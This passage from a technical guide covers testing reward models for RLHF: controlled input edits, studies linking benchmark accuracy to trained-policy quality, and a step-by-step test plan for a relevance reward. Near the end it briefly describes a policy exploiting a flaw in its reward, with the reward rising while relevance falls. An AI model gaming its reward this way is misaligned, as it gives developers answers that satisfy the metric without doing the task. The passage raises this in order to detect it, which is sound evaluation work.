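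### Changing one thing at a time

Changing one part of the input while keeping the rest fixed can show what causes a score, which a benchmark of finished answers can't. The question-swap test showed that a wrong question changes reward models' scores but may leave the gap between two answers' scores the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every question with one fixed instruction. With the original questions, the models' average score for each question's answers correlated with the average human rating at between 0.40 and 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so nearly all of this agreement depended on the models having the question.

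However, a reward model that responds more strongly to a wrong question isn't always better. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select good answers from a large pool, neither the model with the largest loss from wrong questions nor the one with the highest accuracy on the first RewardBench selected the best set. The differences were small, 0.04 to 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

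A test that edits an answer to change its relevance needs a control. For example, deleting a digression also shortens the answer, so a higher score could mean that the reward penalizes digressions or that it penalizes length. Deleting a relevant sentence of the same length for comparison can separate the two explanations.

### Does a good test score lead to good training?

Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-N selection, which involves no training. A Tulu model generated 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. The correlation was lower for the Focus and Ties subsets of RewardBench 2. They attribute this to the seven benchmarks, which cover skills such as math, coding and factual recall and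 don't directly test whether an answer stays on topic.

They then used 17 reward models to train the Tulu model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
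| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two from the policy's family, trained on different prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |

A very low benchmark score was a useful warning, since the worst reward model badly damaged the policy. Above about 50, a higher score did not mean a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, and the three highest-scoring reward models improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and training result was about −0.7. The high scorers also came from a different base model, so this correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

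Four other accuracy measures would have led to much the same choice among these 17 reward models, since their correlations with RewardBench 2 were between 0.89 and 0.97. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse training results.

Later studies also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement of the policy trained with it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, but the results were similar when a GPT judge compared the answers. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar benchmark accuracy, but only one of the policies trained with them kept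 improving. The other collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result.

Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with three rewards, and the reward with the highest RewardBench 2 score produced the weakest policy. That policy scored 71.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while the other two scored 73.6 and 74.8. The rewards' RewardBench 2 scores were close, however, at 66.5 for the highest and 62.9 and 65.6 for the others. The rankings from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted PPO results better than two alternatives did, but the rank correlation was only 0.37. Kim and Seo's readable reward predicted preferences poorly but still trained good chat policies.

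Shang and colleagues offer an explanation. In a simplified policy where changing one answer's probability doesn't directly affect how another answer is represented, the push that training gives answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose $V$ is 0.2, and the policy writes the generic answer E 30% of the time and the unusual answer D 1% of the time. If E's reward is 0.5 and D's is 1.0, the pushes are 0.090 and 0.008. E grows much faster, although D has the higher reward, and the policy can get stuck there for a long time. An accuracy test would find nothing wrong, because the reward ranks D above E.

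The reverse can also happen. If the reward wrongly puts C above A but C's score is below the policy's average, training will usually still make C less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore propose an accuracy measure that counts a ranking as acceptable if

$$\max_k\, r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x, y^+),\, \bar{V}(x)\big\}$$

where $y^+$ is the good answer, the $y_k^-$ are the bad ones, and $\bar{V}$ is an estimate of the policy's average reward for the question. This usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still below 0.4.

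All these studies measured general quality or skills such as math, so a developer would have to test directly whether a reward model with a higher Focus score trains a policy that stays on topic better.

### A test plan for the question about first impressions

The easiest test uses the five prepared answers. A and D should both score higher than B, C and E, by a margin larger than the difference between A and D, as in the scoring of Ties. Four of the rewards described earlier give these results. The judge's grades were invented, and scores are comparable only within a row.

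| Reward | A | D | Best of the others | Lead over the others | Gap between A and D | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.18 | No |
| Rubric that lists particular advice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | No |
| Rubric that accepts any usable tips | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Judge's grade for relevance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

One question is weak evidence, so the developer should prepare similar sets for perhaps 100 open-ended questions. Unlike in Focus, people should check every answer, because it takes judgment to decide whether an answer addresses a nearby question or a reasonable reading of the original.

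The next step is to change one thing at a time. These are the effects that a pure relevance reward should show:

| Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence about the quartz clock from B | The score rises |
| Delete a relevant sentence of similar length from a longer answer | The score hardly changes |
| Put A's advice in other words | The score hardly changes |
| Make A recommend arriving late | The score hardly changes, because bad advice can still be relevant |
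| Add another useful tip to D | The score hardly changes |
| Ask how to write a CV instead | C overtakes A |
| Replace A with a restatement of the question | The score falls sharply |

A reward for overall quality should fail the fourth row, and a reward for completeness should fail the second and fifth. A reward based on how close the answer is to the question should fail the last row.

Human ratings come next because they cost more. The raters should judge ordinary answers, mostly from the policy the developer intends to train. A few answers should come from other models, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. At least three people compare each pair and choose the answer that addresses the question better, or call it a tie, ignoring truth and completeness. The reward can't be expected to agree with the raters more often than they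 agree with one another. If they call A and D a tie but the reward strongly prefers A, that counts against the reward even though no ranking is wrong.

The last test is a short training run, repeated with several random seeds. At regular checkpoints, people compare the policy's answers with those from before training, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons and no ties, a win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so 55% would not be convincing evidence of improvement. The developer should also track answer length and the share of relevant statements. If the reward keeps rising while that share falls, the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward, and the answers that do so belong in the prepared set for the next round.

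Average relevance could stay high even if the policy stops giving answers like D. To check for this, the developer can sample 50 answers to the question about first impressions before training and 50 after, then count the different pieces of advice in each set. If nearly every answer after training recommended punctuality and a smile, and advice about listening had disappeared, the reward would have made the policy's answers less varied without making any of them less relevant.
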